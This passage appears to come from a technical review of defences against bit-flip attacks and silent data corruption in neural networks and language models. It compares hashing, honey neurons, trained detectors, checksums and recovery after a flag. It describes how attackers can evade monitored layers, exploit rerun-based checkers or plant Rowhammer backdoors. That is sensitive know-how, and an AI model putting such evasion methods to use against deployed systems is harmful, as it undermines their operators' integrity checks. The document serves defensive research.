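A perceptron multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the products and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Small changes to the inputs can therefore leave the output unchanged. As a simplified example, suppose the inputs are the weights 5, 20 and −3, all coefficients are 1 and the threshold is 0. The sum is 22, so the output is 1. Flipping the bottom bit of the 5 lowers the sum to 21, and the output is still 1. Flipping its top bit turns the 5 into −123, which lowers the sum to −106 and changes the output to 0.

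The same perceptron misses some large changes. Flipping the top bit of the −3 turns it into 125 and raises the sum to 150, so the output bit is still 1. A longer key, in which each bit comes from different coefficients, would catch more of these changes. It would also depend on more sums near their threshold, where a small change can alter a bit.

The 2020 work also relies on a doubtful assumption to separate attacks from random errors. Hosseini and colleagues, a team that again includes Liu and Wen, object that it treats random errors as if they occurred only in the lower-order bits. If every memory cell is equally prone to errors, one in eight random flips in an 8-bit weight hits the top bit. A classifier that has learned to associate large changes with attacks may then flag a random error as an attack, even if the network's answers don't change.

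### An exact signature of the same layers

HASHTAG also watches only the most sensitive layers, but it replaces the classifier with a hash. Before deployment, the defender reduces the 8-bit weights of each watched layer to a one-byte signature with a Pearson hash. This requires a table T that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. Starting from a fixed value such as 0, the hash takes in the weights x₁, x₂, … one at a time:

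hᵢ = T[hᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ].

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The last value of h is the signature. The system recomputes it while the network runs and raises an alarm if it no longer matches the original.

A miniature version with two-bit numbers needs a table of only four entries, for example T[0] = 2, T[1] = 0, T[2] = 3 and T[3] = 1. It produces these values:

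| Weights | After the first | After the second | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 (intact) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 3, 2 (one changed) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 3, 3 (two changed) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The hash always detects a single changed weight. No number occurs twice in T, so the changed weight produces a different value of h at that point. The remaining steps are identical for the intact and altered layers, and neither the XOR nor the table can turn two different values into the same one, so the final hashes also differ.

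A second changed weight can cancel the first, as in the last row. Of the four values the third weight could take, only the value 3 restores the original signature. With 8-bit weights, only one of 256 values does so, so several changes in one layer go undetected with a probability of 1/256, or about 0.4%. Javaheripi and Koushanfar found about the same rate when they altered between 2 and 16 numbers in streams of 1,000.

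An attacker who knew both the table and the order of the weights could calculate the cancelling value. The defender therefore feeds the weights into the hash in a secret order and keeps the signatures in on-chip memory, which the attacker is assumed to be unable to access.

The paper prints its guaranteed detection rate as (1/256)ˡ, where l is the number of attacked layers in which more than one weight has changed. Read literally, this would guarantee only 0.4% detection for one layer, and even less if the attacker damaged more layers. The expression is really the probability that all of these layers escape, so the detection rate is at least

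1 − (1/256)ˡ.

The bound is 99.6% for one layer and 99.998% for two, and it applies only to watched layers. If any watched layer contains exactly one changed weight, detection is certain.

### How the classifier and the hash compare

Javaheripi and Koushanfar compare the two methods on three networks, taking the classifier's best results from the 2020 paper:

| Network | Method | Attacks detected | False positives | Storage |
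|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Classifier | 96% | 12% | 47 KB |
| ResNet-20 | HASHTAG, 2 layers | 100% | 0% | 0.5 KB |
| ResNet-34 | Classifier | 100% | 4% | 302 KB |
| ResNet-34 | HASHTAG, 3 layers | 100% | 0% | 0.8 KB |
| MobileNet | Classifier | 100% | 6% | 26 KB |
| MobileNet | HASHTAG, 5 layers | 100% | 0% | 1.3 KB |

HASHTAG has a storage advantage because it needs only 256 bytes for its table and one byte for the signature in each watched layer. Computing the hashes added about 0.01% or less to the running time of these networks on an embedded processor. The comparison table gives no running times for the classifier. RADAR, an exact method by Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) that computes short checksums over groups of weights, also had no false positives in the HASHTAG comparison.

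The false-positive column is harder to interpret. A fixed classifier always gives the same answer for the same intact weights, so checking one intact network repeatedly can't produce a rate of 12%. The 12% probably comes from networks with random flips, which Liu, Wen and Wang wanted their method to ignore. If so, the classifier mistook 12% of these harmless changes for attacks. Javaheripi and Koushanfar leave random flips out of their threat model, and their 0% refers to unchanged layers. HASHTAG would flag every random flip that hit a watched layer.

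HASHTAG's 100% detection rates are also partly a result of how Javaheripi and Koushanfar chose the number of layers to check. For each network, they used the smallest number that caught all the attacks in their tests. With three layers instead of five, the rate on MobileNet was 96.2%. An attack on this network needs only about three flips on average, and they can fall in any of 53 layers, so they can easily all miss the checked layers. The remaining 3.8% of attacks went undetected because their flips were in layers that the hash didn't read.

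### Attacks on the layers nobody watches

This is Liu and colleagues' main objection in the NeuroPots paper. They attacked ResNet-20 three times, using a different batch of images for the attack's search each time. The roughly 20 flips in each attack were concentrated in a few layers, but no layer received a flip in all three attacks. They conclude that checking a few layers chosen in advance can easily miss an attack.

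This is consistent with the HASHTAG result on the same type of network, where checking two layers was enough to catch all 50 attacks. Two layers can catch every attack as long as each attack hits at least one of them. Three attacks are too few to show how often an attack would miss both layers. The 50 HASHTAG runs are better evidence for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

An attacker who knows which layers are watched can avoid them. Hosseini and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, using their own implementation of the defence by Liu, Wen and Wang. They allowed one flip per memory page, a limit that Rowhammer imposes in practice. The unprotected network failed after an average of 22.6 flips. Avoiding one watched layer raised the average to only 22.8, and avoiding two raised it to 23.0. Every attack succeeded without triggering the detector.

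HASHTAG has the same problem. Its threat model assumes the attacker may know which layers it monitors, but its tests use the ordinary attack, which doesn't use that knowledge. The secret order protects the signatures of monitored layers but doesn't protect the other layers.

The obvious remedy is to hash every layer. The layers can share one table, so MobileNet's 53 layers would need only 256 + 53 = 309 bytes of storage. The running time grows with the number of weights, but hashing the five watched layers took only 0.1 milliseconds, compared with 182 milliseconds for a full run of the network on an embedded GPU.

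Hosseini and colleagues instead cover every layer but concentrate on the bits that attackers prefer. They divide the weights into groups and change some weights by one step until the top two bits of each group's sum match the bottom two. A flip in a top bit usually breaks the match. In their tests, this method caught every attack and 70% to 99.5% of individual flips. It needed no extra storage and lowered accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points.

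### Planting weights that attract the attack

NeuroPots also checks only a few weights, but tries to control which weights an attacker targets. Liu and colleagues make some neurons, called "honey neurons", more vulnerable than the rest and check their outgoing weights.

The gradient of a weight that leads from neuron i to neuron j equals oᵢ·δⱼ. Here oᵢ is the output of neuron i, and δⱼ measures how strongly the loss depends on the input of neuron j. Increasing oᵢ therefore increases the gradients of all the weights that leave neuron i. In the simpler version of the method, the defender multiplies the neuron's output o by a factor γ greater than 1 and divides each outgoing weight w by γ. The next layer still receives

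(w/γ)·(γo) = w·o,

so the network computes the same answers as before, apart from rounding errors. If a bit flip now adds Δw to the stored weight, the next layer receives

(w/γ + Δw)·γo = w·o + γ·Δw·o.

The flip does γ times as much damage as it would have before, which makes it attractive to an attacker who searches for the most damaging bits. The HASHTAG score would not pick out these weights, because their gradients are γ times as large but the weights are γ times smaller, so the product is unchanged.

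Liu and colleagues choose the neurons at random, spread them over up to ten layers and set γ between 1.1 and 3 for most networks. A checksum covers the outgoing weights in each filter, and protected memory holds a clean copy for repairs. In ResNet-34, these weights are about 0.5% of the total.

They tested six networks with seven types of attack, running each attack 50 times. Four types were designed to avoid the honey neurons, for example by leaving out the neurons with the largest outputs. The checksums detected every attack. Restoring the honey weights brought accuracy to within three percentage points of the original in 85% to 90% of the ordinary attacks and in 75% to 82% of the evasive ones. This could work without undoing every flip because the most damaging flips usually come first and tended to hit honey weights. The defence added 1.1% to 9.7% to the running time and lowered accuracy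 by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. In the same paper's tests, the classifier of Liu, Wen and Wang detected fewer attacks and took far more time.

Adding honey neurons makes the network less safe than before if the checksum fails or somebody switches it off. Under the one-flip-per-page limit, an attacker needed an average of 16 flips to ruin the original ResNet-20 but only 5 to ruin the version with honey neurons.

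An attacker who knows where the honey neurons are can also avoid them all. To counter this, Liu and colleagues turn every neuron in the most sensitive layers into a honey neuron and use a γ below 1 to make some of the others less vulnerable. This doesn't detect the attack, but it makes it much harder. In the strongest setting for ResNet-20, the attacker needed 243 flips instead of 14.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the results apply only to attacks that choose weights by their gradients. An attack that flips the signs of the largest weights, such as the one that needs no data, would probably choose honey weights less often, because dividing them by γ has made them smaller. A random flip in ResNet-34 has about a 0.5% chance of hitting a honey weight, so NeuroPots offers almost no protection against hardware faults in stored weights.

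### Telling harmful changes from harmless ones

A hash doesn't measure how much damage a change has done, so it raises the same alarm for a flip in the lowest bit of an unimportant weight as for one in the highest bit of a sensitive weight. A needless alarm matters little if reloading the weights is quick, but Hosseini and colleagues point out that reloading can make a system such as a self-driving car miss a deadline. A verifier that correctly identified harmless flips could let the car continue and postpone the reload.

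The car's detector should flag changes that affect the network's answers, whatever caused them. Separating attacks from random errors doesn't quite do this. A stray particle that flips the top bit of a sensitive weight does the same damage as an attacker who flips it, but many random flips in top bits are harmless because most weights aren't sensitive. The published comparison reports how often the classifier recognized attacks, but not how well its alarms matched the loss of accuracy caused by individual flips.

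Tolerance also makes some misses unavoidable. To ignore small changes, a classifier must give the same output for many different sets of weights, and a harmful set may be among them. On ResNet-20, the classifier missed 4% of the attacks. A hash has collisions too, but its table distributes them regardless of whether the weights are harmful, and a longer signature can make them as rare as the defender wants. After the hash detects a change, the system can also compare the weights with a clean copy, if one is available, to find exactly which bits changed and test how they affect the answers.

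A verifier can also ignore small changes without learning from examples. *SANAI* (2026) tests two fixed codes for 8-bit weights, with 70,192 injected faults for each. The first stores its check bits in the lowest bits of the weights and detects every single-bit flip. The second rounds the weights to a coarse grid before checking them, so it misses most flips in low-order bits, which do not harm accuracy. But it also misses sign flips, which attackers favour. A sign flip moves a weight by 128 steps, exactly two intervals of the grid, and the code registers only whether the number of intervals is odd or even. The designers could find this gap by arithmetic, but finding a similar one in a trained classifier may take a search through many possible flips.

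The defender can check the weights exactly because they know every correct weight before the network runs. Liu and Wen used sums of weights instead of a classifier in both of their later defences. The defender does not know in advance the correct values that a network will compute from a new input, and no check of the stored weights covers those values.

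## Detectors trained on internal values and generated text

Without correct values to compare against, a verifier can still look for signs of an arithmetic error, such as values that are far too large, an unusual spread of values within a layer, or a sudden rise in the uncertainty of a language model's next-word predictions. Engineers can set limits for these signs by hand or train a classifier on runs with injected faults.

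### Limits on the size of activations

The simplest detector is a range check on activations, the values that one layer computes and passes on to the next. Researchers had applied range checks to neural networks by 2017. They run the intact network on ordinary inputs and record the smallest and largest activation in each layer. During operation, the detector flags any activation beyond 1.1 times those limits. For example, if a layer's largest recorded activation was 20, the detector flags anything above 22.

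In floating-point networks, the detector in this example catches the largest errors, such as those caused by flipping the top exponent bit. It misses errors that leave values within the usual range. For example, flipping the lowest exponent bit of 10 gives 20, which the detector would accept.

The check fails on activations stored as 8-bit integers. Engineers normally choose the step size so that 127 stands for the largest recorded activation. A bit flip can only produce integers from −128 to 127, so the largest possible magnitude is 1.008 times the recorded maximum. A flip that turns 5 into −123 changes the activation greatly but stays below the check's threshold of 1.1 times the range.

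Larger numbers do occur inside an 8-bit network, because the processor adds up the products of 8-bit numbers in a 32-bit accumulator. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a test that flipped single accumulator bits in an attention layer of OpenBioLLM, a medical language model with 8 billion parameters. The model answered 43 exam questions that it gets right without faults, with two trials per question for each group of bits. Flips in the lower 24 bits had no effect. Flips in the top eight changed the generated text in 73 of 86 trials but the chosen answer in only 5, so checking only the chosen answer would miss most of the damage. Each of these flips changes the sum by at least 2²⁴, or about 17 million, so a range check on the accumulators could probably catch many of them.

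Jiao and Yu describe FT2, a range check for language models that needs no activations recorded before deployment. It sets its limits from the activations for an answer's first token and applies them to the later tokens. They quote a 92.92% reduction in silent data corruption for 3.42% more running time. The method depends on the first token's activations being typical of the rest, and a fault that inflated them would presumably raise the limits for the whole answer.

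### The spread of activations in a layer

A fault can also change the distribution of a layer's activations without pushing any of them out of range. Researchers have tried to train detectors on internal values since at least 2018, the year of work by Schorn and colleagues. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023) reduces each distribution to a few quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the activations lies, so the 50% quantile is the median.

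Different errors move different quantiles. If one of a layer's 1,000 activations becomes huge, the maximum jumps and the median stays the same. If a fault shifts all 1,000 by a small amount, the median moves and the maximum may hardly change. For most of the image networks in the 2023 tests, the detector needed only one quantile from each of two layers. It reached up to about 98% coverage, and up to about 96% of its flags were correct. It usually added 0.3% to 1.6% to the running time.

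The tests included corrupted input images as well as memory faults. A detector that reacts to both is useful in a car, where a dirty camera is as dangerous as a faulty chip. But the network still runs correctly on a corrupted image, so flagging that image is a false positive if the detector is meant to find hardware faults, and re-execution would give the same answer.

### A classifier over a language model's probabilities

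RetryTrigger, the detector by Jiao and Yu, works at the output end of the network. Its classifier receives eleven numbers at each step. Four describe the model's confidence: the probabilities of the three most likely tokens and the gap between the top two. Six describe the overall shape of the logits and probabilities, including their spread and asymmetry. The last is the time the step took, which is included because a hardware problem may cause a brief delay.

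One of the shape measures is the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. A fault can push it either way. Scrambled logits spread the probability over many tokens, while an inflated logit for one wrong token makes the model look more certain than before. A rule that repeated only low-confidence steps would let the inflated token through, which is why Jiao and Yu combine several measures.

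To make training examples, they ran each prompt once without a fault and then 100 or 200 times with one or two flipped bits in a single activation. They read every output that differed from the fault-free one and relabelled it as sound if it was grammatical and kept the meaning. They therefore count fewer faults as harmful than Chai and colleagues, who count any changed token.

This produced 122,659 examples from seven models. Jiao and Yu trained a separate classifier for each model with LightGBM, a program that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. On examples held back from training, the classifiers detected 97.5% of the harmful cases on average, and 95.6% of their flags were correct. Logistic regression, which classifies by a single weighted sum, detected 91.8%, but only 54.9% of its flags were correct.

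These are the results for single flipped bits. The last column compares the average time with and without RetryTrigger, using whichever of two ways of running the classifier was faster:

| Model | Corrupted outputs, unprotected | Corrupted outputs, protected | Runs repeated | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMedBERT | 2.36% | 0.28% | 2.4% | 157% |
| RoBERTa | 1.60% | 0.09% | 2.9% | 132% |
| T5-Small | 3.00% | 0.14% | 3.0% | 39% |
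| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 5.65% | 0.41% | 5.6% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.00% | 0.63% | 6.9% | 38% |
| MiniMind | 3.60% | 0.18% | 3.6% | 12% |
| Opt | 4.50% | 0.26% | 4.5% | 180% |

The largest reduction, 95.33%, was on T5-Small, a translation model. Jiao and Yu give the average overhead as 4.12%, but this is the share of runs the system repeated. The added time is much greater, and most of it comes from computing the features and running the classifier. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, these steps added 0.24 seconds to an answer that normally took 0.78 seconds, and repeating runs added 0.05 seconds. A faster implementation could probably reduce the added time, since the features are simple to compute.

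It is also unclear how much the classifier had to learn. According to Jiao and Yu, most of the injected faults produced infinite values or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as infinity minus infinity), which a one-line test can detect without any training. Real defects may look quite different. The tianpan.co blog post *When the Hardware Lies* (2026) reports that in fault-injection studies of permanent GPU defects, only about 1% of silent corruptions involved NaN or infinity, and fewer than 40% of bit-flip events changed just one bit. These figures are second-hand, but if they are roughly right, RetryTrigger's tests contained mostly easy cases.

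### Detectors for training runs

Even a single faulty computation during training can do lasting harm, because the optimizer incorporates the wrong value into the weights. Detectors for this stage monitor the progress of training. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that intermittent faults could cause short spikes in the loss and gradient size, as well as a lasting drift in the weights. Their detector, which does not itself need to be trained, looks for suspicious changes in the size of the weight updates and of the overall gradient.

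Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Failure Behavior of Large Language Model Training Workloads*, instead use a trained detector called LLMFT. According to Xia and colleagues, LLMFT computes hand-chosen features from the training run and passes them to a learned classifier. Both detectors rely on harmful faults causing detectable changes in such overall signals.

### Faults that attention hides

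Xia and colleagues found an important exception in TrainSDC, their 2026 work on faults in language-model training. It concerns attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on the ones before it. For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. The layer scores each available token by comparing its key with the current token's query. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values.

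Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are then about 67%, 24% and 9%. If a fault in a key raises the second score from 1 to 20, nearly all the weight moves to that token, and the model attends to the wrong one. The output is still an average of ordinary values, so no component can be larger than the largest of those values, and a range check on the output would not detect the fault.

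Xia and colleagues trained two small language models, with 135 and 124 million parameters, and injected faults into one type of computation at a time. In 1% of the training steps, they corrupted 100,000 activations, flipping four random bits in each. They compared the loss with that of fault-free runs and recorded the largest rise during training and the rise that remained at the end.

The two measures ranked the faults differently. Errors in the attention values and in the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately after attention) caused the largest jumps in loss, but these faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys caused modest jumps but left some of the largest differences at the end. On the 135-million-parameter model, the pattern held when the team made the faults rarer, moved them to another layer or changed the number of corrupted numbers. A detector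 that relies on jumps in loss will therefore tend to catch the faults that training would have repaired anyway.

In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, the location of a fault mattered much less. Most of the gradients the team corrupted caused similarly large damage.

### TrainSDC's remedy

Xia and colleagues responded with three kinds of protection, none of which uses a trained classifier. For queries and keys, TrainSDC computes everything twice up to the point where they enter the attention calculation, and reduces each result to a 128-bit fingerprint. Half of the fingerprint is an XOR of the raw bits. The other half mixes in the position of each number, so two changes in different places are less likely to cancel out. If the fingerprints differ, TrainSDC discards the step and repeats it before updating the weights.

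For the rest of the forward pass, it monitors the residual connections, the points where a layer adds its result to its own input. If R is the root mean square of the values, a measure of their typical size, the gain is

g = log R(output) − log R(input).

Several GPUs usually train copies of the same model on different text, so the detector can compare each GPU's gain with the median of the others. If R rises by 5% on five GPUs and by 60% on a sixth, the five have gains of about 0.05 and the sixth stands out at 0.47. The detector sets its limits from 100 fault-free steps and from recent history, and checks only four layers. Because it needs other copies for comparison, it wouldn't work in the same way for a single model that answers users.

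The strictness of these limits strongly affects both detection and false alarms. On Llama 3.2-1B, the strictest setting caught all 48 injected events with ten corrupted values but also flagged 16.5% of fault-free steps. The next setting flagged only 1.5% of fault-free steps but caught just 17 of the 48 events. The setting finally chosen was looser still and missed no additional events in this test. In longer runs, TrainSDC raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. With ten corrupted values, the two detectors together caught 43% of the forward faults in Llama and 41% in Qwen3-0.6B. With 100,000 corrupted values, they caught 86% and 78%. These detection rates are for all injected faults, harmful or not.

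Recomputation caught every fault in the queries and keys, which made the gap in detection smaller, but the gap is still in the same part of the network. Of all the missed faults, 29% were one step later, in the attention scores and the softmax weights computed from them. The number missed there was the same for ten corrupted values as for 100,000, which suggests that the residual monitor could hardly detect these faults at all.

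For the backward pass, TrainSDC tries to make faults less harmful instead of detecting them. In the bfloat16 format, flipping exponent bit j (counting from 0) multiplies a number by 2 to the power 2ʲ if the bit was 0, and divides it by the same amount if it was 1. Small gradients have many zeros in the exponent, so flips tend to enlarge them. TrainSDC multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which enlarges every gradient by that factor, then divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before updating the weights.

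A gradient of 2⁻¹⁷, for example, has the exponent code 110, or 01101110 in binary. Bit 4 is 0, so flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. After scaling, the code is 125, or 01111101. Bit 4 is now 1, so the same flip makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, and it just drops out of the update. Scaling doesn't help with the top exponent bit, which is 0 for every number smaller than 2.

### The comparison with LLMFT

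Xia and colleagues also ran several other detectors on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. They injected 813 faults over 814 training steps, about half of them in the forward pass, and corrupted either 10 or 100,000 values each time. The table gives the results for Llama. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a smaller rise is better:

| Method | Rise in perplexity, 10 values | Rise in perplexity, 100,000 values | Added time |
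|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.04 | training failed | none |
| Test for infinity or NaN | 4.04 | 28.60 | about 0% |
| ATTNChecker (checksums in attention) | 4.07 | 25.40 | 7.65% |
| LLMFT's detector | 3.86 | 22.20 | 13.50% |
| Check on the size of updates | 2.49 | 1.25 | 12.10% |
| TrainSDC | −0.003 | 0.17 | 1.65% |

LLMFT's detector prevented very little of the damage from small faults. The update-size check, modelled on the one by Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, did better, although it uses no learned classifier. It worked better with 100,000 corrupted values than with ten, presumably because large faults produce a clear signal and small ones go undetected. In the runs with ten corrupted values, ATTNChecker reduced the largest temporary rise in loss from 0.123 to 0.037 but did not improve the final loss.

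This is not strong evidence against trained detectors. Xia and colleagues ran LLMFT's detector through a "zero-shot oracle-route adapter", a term the paper doesn't define. "Zero-shot" normally means that a system was not retrained for the new setting, and "oracle" that it receives information it would not have in practice. If the detector really had no training on these models and faults, the test shows that it transfers badly, but not how well it works in the setting it was built for. On Qwen, LLMFT's detector added 5.62% to the running time and TrainSDC added 6.76%.

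The team also tested the parts of TrainSDC separately. With ten corrupted values on Llama, recomputing the queries and keys without the other protections reduced the rise in perplexity only from 4.04 to 4.00, while gradient scaling reduced it to 0.07. Most of the damage in this test therefore came through the gradients, even though query and key faults do some of the most lasting damage in the forward pass. With 100,000 corrupted values, only the full combination kept the result close to fault-free training.

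All of these runs were short and used small models at an early stage of training. The loss figures imply a fault-free perplexity of roughly 230, so a rise of 4 is an increase of less than 2%. Faults at almost every step are also far more frequent than they would be on a healthy machine.

### Arithmetic checks that need no training

Exact rules can check some computations without examples of faults. The best known is algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), which adds checksums to a matrix multiplication. Take

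[ 1 2 ] [ 5 6 ] = [ 19 22 ]
[ 3 4 ] [ 7 8 ]  [ 43 50 ].

The columns of the result add up to 62 and 72. Adding the rows of the first matrix gives (4, 6), and multiplying this by the second matrix also gives (62, 72). If a fault changes the 22 to 30, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72 and the check fails. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even without a fault, so the check needs a threshold.

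Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, tested a cheaper rule. Each number in the result is the product of a row x and a column y, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that

|x · y| ≤ ‖x‖ ‖y‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For x = (3, 4) and y = (1, 2), the product is 11 and the bound is 5 × 2.24, or about 11.2. A corrupted result of 22 would break the bound. To save memory, the method uses a single limit for the whole multiplication, based on the longest row and the longest column.

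The bound is an exact range check because it is calculated from the numbers being multiplied rather than from earlier recordings. It is usually much looser than in this example. If x and y have 4,096 entries and point in unrelated directions, their product is typically about 64 times smaller than the bound, because √4,096 = 64. A wrong value can then be dozens of times too large and still pass the check.

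Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 prompts from each of two data sets and flipping one bit in each of 1 to 256 values at a time. On average, the norm bounds detected 99% as many faults as V-ABFT, a recent checksum method with adaptive thresholds. The team suggests that the checksum thresholds may be almost as loose as the norm bounds in practice. Neither method raised a false alarm. Checking the bounds added less than 5% to the running time, and almost nothing on the larger models, while the checksums added about 6% to 13%. Both methods caught mainly flips in the exponent and missed many small errors that still changed the text.

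The bounds did much worse on Mixtral-8x7B, which sends each token to a few of its eight experts, detecting only 55% as much as the checksums. The router, which picks the experts, compares a handful of scores. If two experts score 1.30 and 1.28, an error of 0.03 can send the token to the wrong one, even though both scores are far below the bound.

Jiao and Yu describe a third option, ReaLM (2025), which builds a statistical form of ABFT into the chip. On three language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, it kept the rise in perplexity below 0.29 and added less than 2% to circuit area and power. But its circuits cannot be added to an existing GPU, whereas norm bounds and RetryTrigger need only software.

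An arithmetic check and a trained detector miss different faults. An arithmetic check can catch a large error in a query or key right after the multiplication that produced it, before softmax masks it. It can identify the faulty multiplication and works even if the model's final probabilities look normal. But it confirms only that the processor multiplied the matrices correctly. If a weight has changed in memory, both sides of the ABFT equation use the changed weight and still agree. The software checks that Altenbernd and colleagues tested also skip the multiplications inside attention itself, because fast GPU code merges them with other steps.

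If either method misses an error that enters the key-value cache, where a language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, it cannot detect that error later. Every later token reads the corrupted entry. When Altenbernd and colleagues switched the cache off, fewer faults changed the output. A detector that reads the output probabilities may still detect such an error later, wherever it began, if the error disturbs those probabilities. It cannot detect an error that makes the model pick a wrong token with ordinary confidence. Such a detector could in principle also respond to a corrupted weight, although Jiao and Yu injected only transient faults.

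### From injected faults to real ones

A trained detector learns what its training faults look like, so its results may not hold for other prompts, models or hardware. The evidence that they do hold is strongest for new prompts. Jiao and Yu tested each classifier on ten prompts that it had not seen in training. Two flipped bits corrupted between 10% and 16% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's outputs, depending on the prompt, and RetryTrigger reduced this to 2.74% on the worst prompt. However, the new prompts came from the same kind of task as the training prompts, such as completing code. A general assistant also has to write letters and solve equations, and its ordinary probabilities vary much more.

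Reusing a detector on another model looks harder. Jiao and Yu trained a new classifier for each model and found that the useful features differed. The time per step was one of the best signals for T5-Small, but leaving it out improved the results for RoBERTa and Qwen2.5-Coder. The average logit influenced the BioMedBERT classifier most, yet that classifier worked better without it. Jiao and Yu also expect heavy quantization to change the patterns. An operator who updates or compresses a model would probably have to inject faults again and retrain the classifier.

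The evidence is weakest for real hardware. Jiao and Yu acknowledge that real faults may follow patterns that their simulation lacks, and propose tests with recorded hardware faults. The faulty machines that Ma and colleagues studied produced errors in bursts, whereas each of RetryTrigger's training examples contains a single corrupted activation. Artificial tests have already proved unreliable in the related task of finding defective GPUs. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, report from training at ByteDance that the small synthetic programs normally used for this task miss faults that occur in production.

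Large operators could train detectors on recorded faults instead. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) draw on 35 million GPU hours for their work on detecting silent data corruption during training. Xia and colleagues report that this system also identifies the faulty GPU. But an operator with only a few machines may never record enough faults to train a classifier.

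Norm bounds avoid part of this problem because the inequality holds for every model and prompt and needs no examples. The share of faults they catch still depends on how large the errors from real hardware are. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped random bits, and some of those flips change a number by many orders of magnitude. But a defective multiplier whose results are off by a few percent would almost never break the bound.

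## What the system does after a flag

After a flag, the system has to repeat the computation, repair the weights, move the work to another machine or withhold the answer. The best choice depends on whether the fault is still there. DeepDyve always repeats the computation.

### Accepting the second answer

DeepDyve outputs the second label even if the checker model still disagrees, so false positives add running time but don't reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues report a false-positive rate of zero for the whole system, compared with 0.04% for a range check on CIFAR-10. The comparison is uneven, since a range check followed by a second run would also have a rate of zero.

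The second run repairs some faults and repeats others. Suppose a camera image shows a stop sign, which both models would normally label "stop". In one case, a particle strikes an arithmetic unit while the task model is running and corrupts one product. In the other, an attacker has flipped the top bit of a stored weight, turning 5 into −123.

| Step | Particle strike | Flipped weight |
|---|---|---|
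| Task model, first run | yield | yield |
| Checker model | stop | stop |
| Comparator | mismatch | mismatch |
| Task model, second run | stop | yield |
| Output | stop | yield |

After the particle strike, the second run computes the product correctly. With the flipped weight, the task model reads −123 again and repeats the error, and the system outputs "yield" although the checker model was right.

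Li and colleagues rule out the second case by assuming that the same fault doesn't occur in two consecutive runs. They argue that random faults are too rare to repeat within moments, and that a Rowhammer attack takes several minutes to prepare, far longer than a run. Both arguments concern how soon a new fault could occur, but a bit flipped in memory is still flipped when the second run begins, so the attacker doesn't need to flip it again.

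*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) describes a Rowhammer attack that plants a backdoor in an image classifier, so that the classifier mislabels any picture containing a certain pattern. If the system reruns the classifier after a flag, it uses the same backdoored model until it reloads the weights from disk.

How long a fault lasts depends on where the corrupted value is stored. According to *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), an application typically loads its weights into main memory once but overwrites the intermediate values with each new input. DeepDyve's assumption that a fault will be gone by the second run holds for intermediate values. It also holds for a weight corrupted in a small on-chip buffer, if the second run fetches a fresh copy from main memory, but not for Rowhammer flips in main memory.

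DeepDyve's coverage figures don't reflect this problem, because a fault counts as detected once the two labels differ. Against the bit-flip attack of Rakin and colleagues, coverage on CIFAR-10 was 97.85% with equal impacts. If the flipped weights stayed in memory, the comparator would still flag nearly all the resulting errors, but the second run would correct none of them.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar, who designed HASHTAG, object that DeepDyve has a low detection rate because it accepts the repeated output. They offer no measurement, and "detection" is not quite the right word, since the comparator detects the error before the second run and the system then ignores it. The user is no better off than if the comparator had missed the error when the fault is in the weights, the only kind HASHTAG covers. The objection is wrong for transient faults, because the second run corrects them. DeepDyve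 could address much of the objection by recording the mismatches that remain after the second run.

### Reloading the weights

When a HASHTAG signature doesn't match, Javaheripi and Koushanfar tell the user to remove the running model and reload the original weights from their source. This repairs every corrupted weight, including any that the verifier missed. Reloading requires a trusted copy and takes longer for larger models. A drive that reads 1 GB per second can load ResNet-18's 11 million 8-bit weights (about 11 MB) in about 11 milliseconds, but would take over a minute to load a language model with 70 billion such weights.

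The reloaded weights must come from the trusted copy. Operating systems often keep recently read files in memory, and if the flip is in that cached copy, opening the file again may return the corrupted weights. Reloading also doesn't strengthen the weak memory cells. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) describes Rowhammer flips as repeatable, so an attacker who still has access to the machine can flip the same bits again. Loading the weights into a different part of memory is therefore safer. Reloading can't correct the answers that the model gave before the flag. If the system checks the weights every ten minutes, the operator may have to treat up to ten minutes of answers as suspect.

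### Setting suspicious weights to zero

When a system can't wait for a clean copy of the weights, it can use a cruder repair that takes effect immediately. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that finds the group of weights containing the flipped bit and sets the whole group to zero.

Before deployment, RADAR divides the 8-bit weights of each layer into groups of G weights. It adds up each group and derives two signature bits from the sum M:

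S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

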